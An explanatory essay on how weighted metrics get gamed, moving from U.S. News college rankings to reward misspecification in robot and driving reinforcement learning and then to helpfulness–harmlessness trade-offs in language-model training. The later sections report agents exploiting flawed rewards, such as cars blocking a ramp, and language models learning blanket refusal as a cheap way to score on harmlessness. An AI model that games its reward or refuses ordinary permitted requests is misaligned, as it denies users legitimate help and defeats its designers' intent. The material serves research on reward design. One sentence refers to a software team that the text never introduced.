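| Graduates who earn more than a typical high school graduate | 5% |
| Graduates' earnings within each major (new) | 5% |
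| Faculty resources, spending, test scores and faculty research | 28% |

Four of the measures concern graduation, with a combined weight of 37%. They differ, but a university that graduates more of its students will usually score higher on all of them.

College leaders grade their competitors in a survey that has the largest weight of any single measure in the U.S. News rankings. Kelchen (2023), in *Making Sense of Changes to the U.S. News Rankings Methodology*, writes that these leaders have a long history of giving dubious ratings or marking other institutions down. He says this is why the survey's response rate fell from 68% in 1989 to 48% in 2009 and 30.8% in 2023.

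### How MIT overtook Princeton

In the 2027 edition of the U.S. News college rankings, the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) replaced Princeton, which had been first for 15 years. CBS News' *MIT takes top spot in U.S. News college rankings* reported that the edition included "significant methodology changes". The new earnings measure covers graduates who had received federal aid, four years after they finished. It compares their earnings mainly with those of graduates in the same major elsewhere, so that a university doesn't gain merely because many of its students choose computer science.

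U.S. News also dropped its measure of graduates' federal debt. *2027最新美國大學排名大洗牌 麻省理工學院MIT登綜合大學第一名*, a reprint on the Hong Kong news site HK01, explains why replacing this measure with one of earnings favored MIT over Princeton. Median debt among graduates who had borrowed was about $10,320 at Princeton, compared with $14,768 at MIT. On the new earnings measure, MIT came first and Princeton eighth. MIT's final score was 100 and Princeton's was 99, a difference that a component with a 5% weight could produce by itself.

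The 2027 edition also changed the comparison groups. About 20% of previously ranked institutions moved into new specialized categories, such as business and engineering, according to The Miami Hurricane's *UM climbs nine spots in 2027 U.S. News rankings* (2026). When a university leaves a list, every university ranked below it moves up. This may explain part of the University of Miami's rise from 64th to 55th, but it can't explain how MIT passed Princeton, since Princeton is still on the list.

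Reclassification could have affected the order of the two only indirectly, by changing the group U.S. News uses to standardize scores. The new earnings measure is the more likely cause, because other technical universities rose too. The California Institute of Technology went from 11th to joint 5th, Carnegie Mellon from 20th to joint 14th, and Stevens Institute of Technology from 80th to 59th. Still, The Daily Beast's *College Toppled From No. 1 Ranking After 15-Year Run* credits MIT's research and its students' test scores along with earnings. Measuring how much each change contributed would require recalculating the 2027 data under the old formula.

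### Columbia's figures, component by component

Columbia University entered the U.S. News ranking at 18th in 1988 and reached 2nd in the 2022 edition. In *An Investigation of the Facts Behind Columbia's U.S. News Ranking*, Thaddeus (2022), a mathematics professor at Columbia, checked the figures behind that rise against other records. The table shows the weights from the 2022 formula.

| Component | Weight | Figure behind the ranking | Thaddeus's comparison |
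|---|---|---|---|
| Classes with under 20 students | 8%, shared with the next row | 82.5% | 62.7–66.9% |
| Classes with 50 or more students | – | 8.9% | 10.6–12.4% |
| Full-time faculty with the highest degree in their field | 3% | 100% | at most 96% |
| Faculty who are full-time | 1% | 96.5% | 74.1% |
| Students per faculty member | 1% | 6 | about 8 to 11 |
| Financial resources per student | 10% | $3.1 billion spent on instruction | $2.1 billion in Columbia's financial statements |
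| Six-year graduation rates | 22.6% | 96% overall | 92% with transfer students |

To check class sizes, Thaddeus compiled the enrollment of every relevant course from Columbia's public directory. He could not tell which of 939 graduate-level classes had undergraduates in them, so he calculated the percentages twice, once assuming none did and once assuming all did. The true figure had to lie between the two results, and neither was close to 82.5%.

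Thaddeus found 69 Columbia College faculty members without the highest degree in their field. Many of them taught languages or the arts, and one had won a Nobel Prize. The figures on full-time and part-time faculty conflicted even more. Columbia told U.S. News that it had 173 part-time faculty outside medicine but told the federal government that it had 1,662. Thaddeus could not explain the difference.

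Columbia's 2008 student-faculty ratio left out graduate students whom the guidelines said to include. Universities had to show their calculations only for that year. Thaddeus found signs that all of the top ten universities did something similar. This put universities that followed the guidelines at a disadvantage.

The spending figure depended mainly on how Columbia classified its expenses. Its two sets of accounts for 2020 had the same total, $5,037,252,000, but the financial statements listed $1.2 billion for patient care, while the version for the government had no line for it. Thaddeus concluded that Columbia had entered much of its patient care spending as instruction. U.S. News counted instruction in full but multiplied research spending by the share of students who were undergraduates, which was about one third at Columbia. A dollar therefore raised Columbia's score about three times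 as much under "instruction" as under "research". New York University, which also runs hospitals, kept patient care out of its instruction figure.

Thaddeus found nothing false in Columbia's graduation rates, but they left out transfer students, who made up over 30% of its new undergraduates. Of the transfer students who entered in 2012–13, 85% graduated within six years, compared with 96% of other students. Including them would have moved Columbia from 6th to 26th on graduation rate and lowered the rate for students with Pell Grants from 93% to 83%. A university could therefore raise its score by concentrating on the students included in the rate. Thaddeus notes that Columbia gave transfer students less generous financial aid.

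Columbia at first stood by its data. In June 2022 it said it would not submit figures for the next edition while it reviewed its data, and that September it admitted that it had used outdated or incorrect methods for class sizes and faculty degrees. It also published the standard data sheets it had previously kept private. These showed that about 57% of classes had fewer than 20 students, which was lower than Thaddeus's estimate for an earlier year. U.S. News then ranked Columbia 18th. In 2025 the university agreed to pay $9 million to settle a lawsuit by students over the figures.

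U.S. News had no new submission from Columbia that year, so it relied on public data and its own survey. A change of source can also move a rank, so the fall of 16 places does not show how much the wrong figures had raised Columbia's position. The four components that depended on disputed counts of classes, faculty and students had a combined weight of 13%, but scores near the top are so close that even components with small weights can decide the order.

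### False figures, relabeling and real changes

A university can raise a component of its ranking score by reporting a false number, by reporting a true number in a category that counts for more, by making a real but narrow change, or by improving. The first three need different remedies. Audits catch false numbers, but they don't stop a university from making a real change only to raise its score.

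Temple University's business school in Philadelphia reported false data to U.S. News, which ranked its online MBA first every year from 2015 to 2018. The school said that all 255 of its new students had submitted scores on the GMAT, an admissions test, when only 50 had. The true figure would have reduced the school's credit for test scores, because U.S. News lowered that credit when fewer than 75% of students had submitted them. The rule was meant to stop schools from reporting only their best applicants' scores, but it relied on a percentage that the school itself supplied. A jury convicted the former dean of fraud in 2021, and a judge sentenced him to 14 months in prison.

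Clemson University in South Carolina set out in 2001 to become one of the top 20 public universities, and by 2008 it had risen from 38th to 22nd. Inside Higher Ed reported that Catherine Watt, who had run Clemson's institutional research, described its methods at a conference in 2009. Clemson cut classes of 20 to 25 students to 18 or 19, but let a class of 55 grow to 70 because it was already in the worst size band. Watt also said that Clemson officials rated other universities below average in the peer survey. Clemson denied any unethical conduct and said that its academic quality had improved.

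Suppose a course has two sections of 22 students and one of 55, and the university moves three students from each small section into the large one.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Section sizes | 22, 22, 55 | 19, 19, 61 |
| Share of sections with under 20 students | 0% | 67% |
| Share of sections with 50 or more | 33% | 33% |
| Average class size that a student experiences | 40.3 | 44.9 |

The class-size score improves although the average student now sits in a larger class. An audit would find nothing wrong, because every count is accurate. U.S. News calculated the score as a weighted average of the shares of classes in five size bands, so moving a student within a band had no effect on it. This flaw comes from how U.S. News converted enrollments into a score, and it would have existed even if class size had been the only component. Class size counted for 8% of the weighted sum, so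 the maneuver also raised a university's overall score.

Northeastern University in Boston combined narrow changes with real improvements. Max Kutner's *How to Game the College Rankings*, published in Boston magazine in 2014, describes how Richard Freeland, who became the university's president in 1996, made a higher U.S. News rank an explicit goal. The university lowered the limits on many classes to 19 students. It also built more student housing, because students who live on campus are more likely to stay and graduate. If the housing helps students finish their degrees, they benefit whatever the president's motive was. The university rose from 162nd in 1996 to 98th ten years later, but the rise alone can't show how much came from the housing and how much from the class limits.

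U.S. News has since closed some of these routes. In 2023 it dropped class size and faculty degrees from the formula and, as Kelchen notes, mostly stopped using data supplied by colleges. This makes false reporting harder, but it also leaves out some information applicants may care about, such as class size, which the federal government does not collect.

### What a higher rank costs

*Modeling Change and Variation in U.S. News & World Report College Rankings* (Gnolek, Falciano and Kuncl, 2014) provides the most direct evidence of what it takes to raise a university's rank through each component. Gnolek, Falciano and Kuncl rebuilt the U.S. News formula closely enough to predict the ranks, then changed one component at a time to see what the University of Rochester in New York State, then ranked in the mid-30s, would need to reach the top 20.

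Rochester would have had to raise average faculty pay by about $10,000 to gain one place, and spend about $12,000 more per student to gain another. Doing both would have cost $112 million a year. The study also concluded that changes of up to four places in either direction were noise, so Rochester could have spent that money without a rise distinguishable from chance.

Faculty pay had a weight of 7% at the time and class size 8%. Lowering a class limit from 20 to 19 costs very little, so universities with limited budgets chose to lower class limits, which gave them far more weight for the money. The Rochester figures are estimates for one university under an old formula, and they assume that competitors change nothing. If competitors also raise salaries, moving up a place costs more. The cost of improving a university's result in the survey of other universities' leaders is harder to estimate,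 because a university cannot buy a better reputation directly.

The noise also matters for this year's results. Pepperdine University in California rose from 84th to 80th in the 2027 edition. A year earlier, its dean had told the Pepperdine Graphic that moves of two or three places are insignificant. CBS News' *Here's how Michigan schools rank in the 2027 Best National Universities* reports U.S. News' caution that rank changes can reflect normal fluctuations in the data.

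### Paid affiliations and publication counts

Global rankings depend more on research, so universities can spend money to raise different components of their scores. The Shanghai ranking, for example, gives a 20% weight to a university's number of highly cited researchers, which it takes from a list published by the data company Clarivate. A university can train such researchers over decades, hire them from other universities, or pay them to name it as their employer.

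*Saudi Universities Offer Cash in Exchange for Academic Prestige* (Yudhijit Bhattacharjee, *Science*, 2011) reported that King Abdulaziz University in Jeddah had recruited more than 60 highly cited scientists to part-time posts. One offer was for $72,000 a year. The scientists kept their jobs elsewhere and added the university to their entries on the list of highly cited researchers. The Shanghai ranking later counted only the main affiliation, so scientists had to list the second employer as their main one for it to count, and some did. In 2023 the University of Córdoba in Spain suspended one of the country's most cited chemists for 13 years without pay over his posts at other universities, including King Saud University in Riyadh.

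A part-time professor can benefit a university, for example by advising doctoral students and working on joint projects. But the ranking gives the university the same credit for listing a researcher's name as for hosting a full laboratory, and listing the name costs much less.

Lokman Meho's *Gaming the Metrics* (2025) looks for signs of similar behavior in publication records. From the 1,000 universities that publish the most, Meho selected 18 in India, Lebanon, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates. Their output had grown extremely fast, by as much as 965%, while their researchers' share of first and corresponding authorships, which usually go to those who led the work, had fallen sharply. Meho also found growing numbers of authors with implausibly high output, groups that heavily cited and co-published with one another, many articles in journals that citation databases had since removed,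 and rising retraction rates.

These patterns are consistent with an attempt to raise ranking scores but do not prove one. Meho chose the 18 universities because they looked unusual, so they can't be used to estimate how common the behavior is. Fast growth with fewer lead authorships could also come from new research money and international collaboration. Some of the other signs, particularly the retractions and removed journals, are harder to explain that way. Meho works at the American University of Beirut, which competes with other Lebanese universities.

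To detect such cases, Meho proposed a Research Integrity Risk Index, which combines a university's retraction rate with its share of articles in removed journals. The first version scales both from 0 to 1 against a reference group and averages them. The index is therefore also a composite, and nobody has justified how it weights retractions against articles in removed journals. If rewards were attached to it, universities would also have a reason to avoid retractions, which correct the scientific record. A university that investigates its own researchers will have more retractions than one that ignores complaints. Researchers may also have published in a journal years before a database removed it. The index is therefore more useful for choosing which universities to examine than for deciding which to punish.

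### The case for rankings

Defenders argue that applicants need help comparing hundreds of universities and that a ranking lets them do it with little effort. LaMont Jones, managing editor for education at U.S. News, told CBS News that the publication's goal was to give families "clear, actionable data" on costs and returns. There is good evidence that applicants use the rankings. *Salience in Quality Disclosure* (2013), by Michael Luca and Jonathan Smith, found that a rise of one place increased applications by about 1%. When U.S. News listed colleges alphabetically but gave readers the same data and methods, the underlying rank had no effect on applications.

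This supports the claim that a single number reaches people whom a table does not. It is less clear that the number helps them choose well, because applicants responded to differences of one place, which are noise according to the Rochester study. Thaddeus adds that the weights don't match any particular student's needs. An engineering student may prefer the 46th university to the 47th because small classes raised its rank, but those classes are often advanced humanities courses that the student will never take. Thaddeus recommends government websites that report the components separately.

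Publishing the components separately also lets colleges choose which to mention. New College of Florida fell 15 places to 150th among liberal arts colleges in the 2027 edition, 74 places below its 2023 position. *How Colleges Spin Rankings Outcomes* (Moody, 2026) reports that the college's press release praised its gains in financial resources, full-time faculty and the academic profile of new students, but left out the overall rank. A college spokesperson blamed the peer survey. An alumni group used the overall rank to dispute the college's account. The overall rank can't show whether the college became worse, but it made the selective reporting easy to spot.

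Rankings can also prompt improvements. U.S. News once gave weight to how many applicants a university rejected, so a university could raise its score by rejecting more of them, which did not improve anyone's education. It now gives 11% of the weight to the graduation of low-income students, and a university that helps more of them finish has done some good even if its motive was to raise its rank. Thaddeus predicts that universities will respond to the emphasis on graduation by passing weak students and rejecting brilliant but erratic applicants. The ranking would not distinguish a graduation rate that rose because of better support from one that rose because of easier grades.

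## Hand-weighted reward functions in robotics and simulated control

Engineers train many robots with reinforcement learning, in which an algorithm adjusts the robot's behavior only to raise a number that the engineers have defined, usually a weighted sum. This training has no check comparable to the students and staff who may object when a university cuts something the rankings ignore.

### A reward function for a walking robot

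A reward function produces a number at every time step, depending on the robot's situation, its action and the result. The return is the total over an episode, which is one attempt at the task:

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

Here r_t is the reward at step t, and γ is a discount factor of at most 1. Later rewards count for less when γ is below 1. Training searches for the policy, or rule for choosing actions, with the highest expected return.

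*CARO* (2026), a paper on four-legged robots, uses a reward function with 14 terms.

| Term | Weight |
|---|---|
| Closeness to the commanded speed | +1.0 |
| Closeness to the commanded turning rate | +0.5 |
| Time each foot spent in the air, minus half a second, counted on landing | +1.0 |
| Vertical speed, squared | −2.0 |
| Roll and pitch speed, squared | −0.05 |
| Tilt of the body, squared | −0.2 |
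| Deviation from a body height of 0.36 m, squared | −1.0 |
| Joint torque, squared | −0.00001 |
| Joint acceleration, squared | −0.00000025 |
| Change in the action since the last step, squared | −0.01 |
| Number of collisions | −1.0 |
| Joint movement past its limits | −10.0 |
| Distance of the joints from their default pose | −0.05 |
| Speed of feet slipping on the ground | −0.05 |

The largest weight is 40 million times the smallest, mostly because the terms have different units. The weight of −10 on joint limits has almost no effect on a robot that never reaches them, while the tiny weight on torque applies at every step. The relative weights also vary between research teams. Perfect speed tracking offsets the penalty for 100,000 units of squared torque in *CARO*, but only 7,500 in the reward function in *Bridging the Gap* (2026) for three small quadrupeds made by the Chinese company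 Unitree. Differences between the robots may justify some of that gap.

### How standing still or falling over can win

In *Bridging the Gap*, a quadruped that should move at speed c and actually moves at speed v earns

1.5 · exp(−(c − v)² / 0.25)

per step for tracking. A robot that stands still therefore earns something too, and at low commanded speeds it earns nearly as much as one that walks.

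| Commanded speed | Reward for walking at that speed | Reward for standing still | Extra penalty at which standing wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 m/s | 1.50 | 1.28 | 0.22 |
| 0.5 m/s | 1.50 | 0.55 | 0.95 |
| 1.0 m/s | 1.50 | 0.03 | 1.47 |

Suppose that walking raises the torque at each of the robot's 12 joints from 10 to 14 newton-meters. The sum of the squares rises by 1,152, which lowers the reward by 0.23 at the paper's torque weight of −0.0002. Standing still then earns more reward than walking when the commanded speed is 0.2 m/s, but not at the higher speeds. If the torque weight were ten times as large, the reward would fall by 2.3, which is more than the maximum tracking reward, and the best policy would be to ignore every command to move.

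The air-time term in *CARO* also favors standing still. A foot that lands after 0.3 seconds in the air earns −0.2, so a robot loses reward with each quick step but loses none by staying motionless. *Around the World* (2026), on a 270-gram quadruped, avoids this by counting only air time above half a second and never letting the term go below zero. It also makes the tracking reward much narrower, so a robot that stands still when told to move at 0.2 m/s earns about 0.001 out of a possible 3. However, a robot early in training that moves at 0.05 m/s earns only 0.03, which is little incentive to start walking.

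When a fall ends the episode, a robot can score higher by falling early. If penalties exceed rewards by 0.1 per step, a robot that stays up for 1,000 steps scores −100 and one that falls after 10 steps scores −1. Designers can penalize the fall itself, and *Bridging the Gap* sets a termination weight of −200 for a Unitree humanoid. With a discount factor of 0.99, the future losses that a fall avoids add up to at most 100 times the loss per step, so a penalty of 200 outweighs them unless the robot loses more than 2 per step.

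The other common remedy is to reward the robot for staying upright. The simulated one-legged robot in *Variable-Impedance Muscle Coordination under Slow-Rate Control Frequencies and Limited Observation Conditions* (2025) receives 1 point for each step in which it has not fallen and up to 1 more for moving at the target speed of 1 m/s. If we ignore the smaller reward terms, standing for 1,000 steps earns 1,000 points, so moving at the target speed earns more only if the robot lasts more than 500 steps before falling. With a discount factor of γ = 0.99, the break-even point drops to 69 steps. The discount factor, which engineers often treat as a technical setting, therefore changes which behavior the same weights favor.

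### The bicycle that circled its goal

Many of these terms specify how the robot should walk rather than what it should accomplish by walking. Engineers add these terms, called shaping rewards, because a robot rewarded only for success may never succeed by chance and so never learn. But in 1998 Jette Randløv and Preben Alstrøm reported that a simulated bicycle given a shaping reward for progress towards a goal learned to ride in a loop, collecting the reward over and over.

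Suppose the bicycle earns a point for each meter it moves closer to the goal and loses nothing for moving away. Riding straight to a goal 100 meters away earns 100 points. A loop that goes 10 meters closer and 10 meters back earns 10 points, so eleven loops earn 110, more than riding straight to the goal.

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, traced well-known bugs of this kind to the form of the shaping reward and gave a form that avoids them. The designer chooses a potential Φ, which is any function of the state, and adds

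F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

to the reward for moving from state s to state s′. If Φ is minus the distance to the goal and γ is 1, the bicycle earns 10 points for riding 10 meters closer and loses them on the way back. In general, when you add up the discounted shaping rewards over T steps, each intermediate potential appears once with a plus and once with a minus, which leaves

γ^T·Φ(s_T) − Φ(s₀)

If the designer sets Φ to zero wherever an episode can end, the shaping reward adds only −Φ(s₀) to the return. That amount depends only on where the robot starts, so it shifts every policy's return equally and doesn't change which policy is best. Wiewiora proved in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that, for several learning algorithms, the shaping reward has the same effect as giving the agent better initial estimates of how good each action is.

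*Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* also proves that any added reward that is not potential-based can change the best policy in some environment. A designer who knows the environment well may still add such a reward safely. The 1999 result covers only potentials that stay fixed during training, though later work extended it to changing ones, according to the lecture notes *Reward Shaping*.

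Potential-based shaping leaves the optimal policy unchanged, even if the original reward favors the wrong behavior. If the torque penalty makes standing still optimal, standing still remains optimal after shaping, and the robot may learn it sooner. The theorem concerns the optimal policy, which a training run may never reach. It also doesn't apply to the torque penalty itself, because the penalties don't cancel out when the robot returns to an earlier state. A designer who wants to save energy for its own sake needs the penalty to affect which policy is optimal, and so has to decide how much weight to give it.

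### What published driving rewards imply about crashes

Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021), in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, reviewed 19 publications that used reinforcement learning to drive cars, nearly all in simulation, and studied ten of them in detail. To find how the reward functions weighed progress against collisions, they calculated the return of three hypothetical drives: one that arrives safely, one that goes well until it crashes halfway, and one in which the car stays parked.

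| Drive | Reward for crossing intersections (2018) | Reward from the CARLA simulator paper (2017) |
|---|---|---|
| Arrives | 0.8 | 1,003 |
| Stays parked | −1.0 | 0 |
| Crashes halfway | −10.1 | 501 |

Seven of the nine reward functions that allowed the comparison scored a car that crashes halfway through its route above one that stays parked, though almost anyone would prefer the parked car. The CARLA reward gives 1 point per meter of progress and deducts 0.00002 for total collision damage, so a fiftieth of a millimeter of progress offsets wrecking the car. The crash also ends the episode and forfeits the reward for the rest of the route, but half a route still earns more than staying parked. The parked car would score higher only if the weight on damage exceeded 501.

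For the two rewards that passed this test, Knox and colleagues found the probability p of a safe arrival at which driving and staying parked are equally good:

G(parked) = p·G(arrives) + (1 − p)·G(crashes)

For the intersection reward, −1 = 0.8p − 10.1(1 − p), which gives p ≈ 0.835, or about five safe trips for every crash. The route is about 20 meters long, so this reward favors driving over staying parked even if the car crashes every 110 meters. For the stricter of the two rewards, the threshold is about one crash per kilometer, which Knox and colleagues estimate is 2,000 times the crash rate of drunk American drivers aged 16 or 17.

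The comparison is rough because the human figures count police-reported crashes on all kinds of roads, while these two rewards were for short, difficult routes. Also, one of the seven reward functions that ranked the crash higher came from a racing game. But a factor of 2,000 leaves plenty of room for error. That factor reflects the crash rates the reward functions would allow, not how often the trained cars crashed.

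Designers use such light penalties because an untrained car crashes constantly, and if the penalty is too large, it will learn to stay parked, just as an overpenalized robot learns to stand still. Knox and colleagues reply that designers could start with a small penalty and raise it to its true value as the driving improves. They suggest finding that value by expressing every term in money, and note that the US Department of Transportation valued a statistical life at $11.6 million in 2020. Another option is constrained reinforcement learning, which sets a limit on crashes instead of a penalty.

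Thirteen of the 19 publications that Knox and colleagues reviewed used shaping rewards, such as rewards for staying in the middle of the lane or overtaking. Of the ten papers they studied in detail, eight used shaping rewards, and none of those eight separated them from the true reward or discussed whether they were safe. Eight research teams told Knox and colleagues how they had chosen their rewards, and all had adjusted the terms or weights by trial and error until the car drove acceptably.

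### What experts get wrong

Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023), in *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, watched 30 people with training in reinforcement learning, mostly doctoral students, design rewards for a small task. An agent on a grid has 200 steps and should spend as many of them as possible not hungry. It can eat only when it isn't thirsty, and the food and water are in different corners. The participants had an hour to choose a learning algorithm, its settings, and four reward values, one for each combination of hungry or not and thirsty or not.

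A reward of 1 for each step without hunger, and 0 otherwise, would have specified the task exactly, and every available algorithm could learn from it. Still, 97% of the participants added shaping, and 53% submitted rewards whose best policy was wrong for at least some positions of the food and water.

The main cause was that participants treated the four numbers as grades. In their comments, 83% ranked the states by how good each one was, and only 30% considered how rewards would add up over time. One participant gave 1 for being neither hungry nor thirsty, 0.3 for being only hungry, −0.35 for being only thirsty and −1 for being both. The best policy under these rewards is to stay at the water and drink indefinitely, even though the ranking looks sensible. When the food is nine steps away, a successful trip earns about 2.7 points on the way there and 9 while the agent eats, then loses 9 on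 the thirsty walk back. Staying at the water for 0.3 per step yields more reward.

Booth and colleagues also found that 15 of 22 participants had overfitted their rewards to an algorithm or its settings. They retrained every reward each participant had tried, using three standard algorithms, and counted the submitted reward as overfitted if an earlier one did much better with at least one algorithm. This test is fairly easy to fail, since participants had not designed their rewards to work with all three. In one case, though, the earlier reward produced 138,092 steps without hunger over a training run, compared with 1,031 for the submitted one.

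In a larger computer experiment that supports the finding, Booth and colleagues trained agents with 5,196 reward functions and ranked the functions by how well the agents did. The rankings at discount factors of γ = 0.99 and γ = 0.8 had a correlation of only 0.07. All of this evidence comes from one toy task, and real robots have more terms to balance. But in a separate survey of 24 experts, 92% had designed their latest reward function by trial and error.

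### Wrong weights and more capable agents

Designers who tune a reward by trial and error test it on the agent they have at the time. In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) studied what happens when a more capable agent optimizes the same reward. They built nine flawed rewards for simulations of traffic, a COVID epidemic, blood sugar control and an Atari game, and trained neural networks of very different sizes on each. They then scored the trained networks using the reward they had intended.

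| Flaw in the reward | Cases | True reward fell in larger networks | Of these, fell suddenly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right components, wrong weights | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| Wrong or missing component | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| Component measured in too small an area | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Only one of the misweightings, too small a penalty for changing lanes in traffic, caused harm as networks grew. The others were too small a penalty for acceleration, for COVID's harm to health, and for jerky movement in the Atari game. The Atari misweighting did cause harm when Pan and colleagues trained an agent for longer, since the true reward rose and then fell.

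"The Effects of Reward Misspecification" (Pan et al., 2022) gives its best-known example of a sudden drop in performance in a simulation of cars merging onto a highway. The goal was short commutes, but the reward function used average speed instead. Small networks learned to merge with little disruption. Larger ones stopped their own cars on the ramp so that the more numerous cars on the highway never had to slow down. This raised the average speed but left the passengers on the ramp stuck.

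These results fit the theoretical finding that underweighting a component usually does less damage than omitting it, but four misweightings are too few to show how often wrong weights are harmless, and the size of each error also matters. The sudden drops are the more useful warning, because a designer who tested only small networks would have seen no decline to extrapolate. Checking whether the reward correlated with the goal would not have helped much either, since the correlation was positive in most of the cases that failed. Pan and colleagues tried to detect bad policies by comparing their actions with those of a trusted policy, but each detector did little better than chance, or worse, on at least one task.

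### Rewards that language models write

A language model can now do the trial and error of designing a reward. Eureka, an early example, had GPT-4 write reward code, trained agents with it and revised the code over many training runs. It matched human experts in 83% of 29 simulated environments, according to *Act-Observe-Rewrite* (2026). This saves labor, but human experts are a modest standard if half of them fail on a small grid. Automating the search also doesn't stop a reward from overfitting to the algorithm used to test it.

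*Causal Reward World Models* (2026) measured two failures in rewards from Eureka and a similar system, URDP, on 20 tasks for robot hands. The reward gave the robot nothing useful to learn from in 21.2% of Eureka's cases and 12.6% of URDP's. In another 10.4% and 4.7% of cases, respectively, the robot earned a high reward while failing the task. The paper proposes a competing method, so its choice of tasks may disadvantage the older systems. It also has no hand-written rewards for comparison. Still, the results show that automation has not eliminated either failure.

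One component can still rise at the expense of another. *medR* (2026), which also promotes its own method, tested reward code written by GPT-5 for treating sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The resulting treatment policy scored 0.73 on survival but 0.50 on competence, which the paper takes as a sign of inefficient or unsafe amounts of treatment.

Evaluation is another weak point. *RDA* (2026), which describes an AI agent that designs rewards, uses GPT-4.1 to rate, from videos, how well the trained robots followed the instruction. Its developers chose GPT-4.1 instead of GPT-5 to reduce bias between the model that generates rewards and the one that judges them, but a mistake that both models make could still go undetected.

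### Checking the weights against people's preferences

People who can't name a weight can often say which of two behaviors is better, and each answer narrows the possible weights. If someone prefers behavior A to behavior B, the weights must satisfy

w₁(a₁ − b₁) + … + w_K(a_K − b_K) > 0

where a_k and b_k are the totals of term k under each behavior. In the CARLA reward, preferring a parked car to a certain crash implies a weight of more than 501 on damage. Someone who would also stay parked at a crash risk of one in 1,000, but would drive at one in 100,000, puts the weight between about 1 million and 100 million. *A Framework for Designing Reward Functions* (2026) fits weights in this way, after selecting terms that measure the outcomes people care about without counting any of them twice. If no weights satisfy all the answers, the answers may be inconsistent, a term may be missing, or a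 weighted sum may be the wrong rule.

*Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (2025) scores how well an existing reward function agrees with a person's preferences. It warns that the score can mislead if those preferences don't reflect what the person believes.

Both approaches depend on someone comparing the right behaviors, and few people would think to ask about a car that waits on a ramp forever. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) addresses this by first training an agent on the hand-written reward. People then compare the agent's behavior with that of a reference policy, and the method corrects the reward only where it was too high. This lets people see the loophole, provided the agent is capable enough to find it during training.

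## Combining helpfulness and harmlessness in language-model training

Nobody can write a formula for a good answer to any question a user might ask, so developers of language models learn the reward from people's comparisons. People read two answers to the same prompt and choose the better one. The developers then train a reward model to give each answer a score r, so that the difference between two scores predicts which answer people will choose:

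P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

An answer that scores one point higher than another should win 73% of comparisons, and one that scores three points higher should win 95%. Next, the language model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. Developers usually subtract a penalty for drifting too far from the original language model, so the reward has two components even when there is only one reward model.

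### Where the two goals conflict

For most requests, the most helpful answer is also harmless. If someone wants a summary of an article, the possible answers hardly differ in harmfulness, so the best one is the most helpful. But if someone wants help robbing a bank, a more useful plan is also more harmful.

Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, measured the conflict between helpfulness and harmlessness at Anthropic. They collected two sets of comparisons. In one, crowdworkers asked for help with ordinary tasks and chose the more helpful answer. In the other, crowdworkers tried to provoke bad behavior and chose the more harmful answer, which the researchers treated as the worse of the two. Reward models trained on only one set did much worse than chance on the other. Those trained only on helpfulness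 tended to prefer the harmful answers, and those trained only on harmlessness tended to prefer the unhelpful ones.

Reward models trained on a mixture of helpfulness and harmlessness data did well on both, and the larger models were less sensitive to the proportions. When the researchers gave the harmlessness data ten times as much weight, accuracy on helpfulness fell by 7.4% in the smallest model but only 1.5% in the largest. They suggest that the models may first classify the request and then apply the matching standard. In that case, a mixed reward model does not add helpfulness and harmlessness with fixed weights, and the conflict between them shrinks as the model gets better at distinguishing requests. Adding comparisons of summaries to the mixture did not reduce accuracy on anything, so combining goals in one score does not always create a conflict.

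### Refusal as a cheap way to score well

Early in the project, many of the models trained on the mixed reward gave the same exaggerated response to any remotely sensitive question, such as recommending therapy to users who expressed any displeasure. Bai and colleagues separated the scores by type of prompt and found that harmlessness scores were near the top of the range in the comparison data, while helpfulness scores were in the middle. They concluded that training had gone too far on harmlessness and not far enough on helpfulness.

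This failure had a similar cause to that of the software team that wrote documentation instead of fixing security flaws. A reply like "I can't answer that" probably earns a very good harmlessness score. To use it, a model only has to recognize harmful requests, which is much easier to learn than giving helpful answers.

The data collection method made this worse. Crowdworkers always continued the conversation with the more harmful answer, so the data contained little guidance on what makes an excellent reply to a harmful request, such as one that explains the danger and tries to talk the person out of it. The researchers partly solved the problem by using more helpfulness prompts in reinforcement learning, which shifted the balance between the goals without changing the reward model. Crowdworkers found the final models very helpful and much less harmful than models trained only to be helpful.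 In *Constitutional AI* (2022), Anthropic researchers started with purely helpful models and then trained them to be harmless.

### Formulas for combining two scores

A single reward model trained on mixed data hides the exchange rate between helpfulness and harmlessness in the proportions of the data. Developers who train two reward models have to choose a formula, and the most common is a weighted sum:

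R = w·r_help + (1 − w)·r_safe

Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*, show how adding helpfulness and harmlessness scores can go wrong. With equal weights, an answer that would beat a reference answer 90% of the time on both measures gets the same total as one that would win 99% of the time on one but only 45% on the other. This is because reward model scores are on a log-odds scale, where moving from 90% to 99% adds as much as moving from 45% to 90%.

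Their alternative is to choose a reference answer for each component, good enough that any answer people prefer to it counts as good. The reward is then

R = ln σ(r_help − ref_help) + ln σ(r_safe − ref_safe)

Each term is the logarithm of the probability that the answer is good on that component. Adding the logarithms multiplies the probabilities, so if the two judgments are independent for a given answer, R is the logarithm of the probability that the answer is good on both. The balanced answer now has a 0.81 probability of being good on both, and the unbalanced one has 0.45.

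The exchange rate between the components also changes with the answer. The slope of ln σ(z) is 1 − σ(z), the probability that the answer is not good on that component. For the unbalanced answer, a small gain in z on the weak component therefore counts 0.55 / 0.01 = 55 times as much as an equal gain on the strong one.

The designer still has to decide how much each component matters, because lowering the reference for one component makes further gains on it count for less. The independence assumption can also fail. If half of people find an answer helpful and half find it harmless, the formula predicts that 25% find it both, but the true share could be anywhere from 0% to 50%, depending on how much the two groups overlap.

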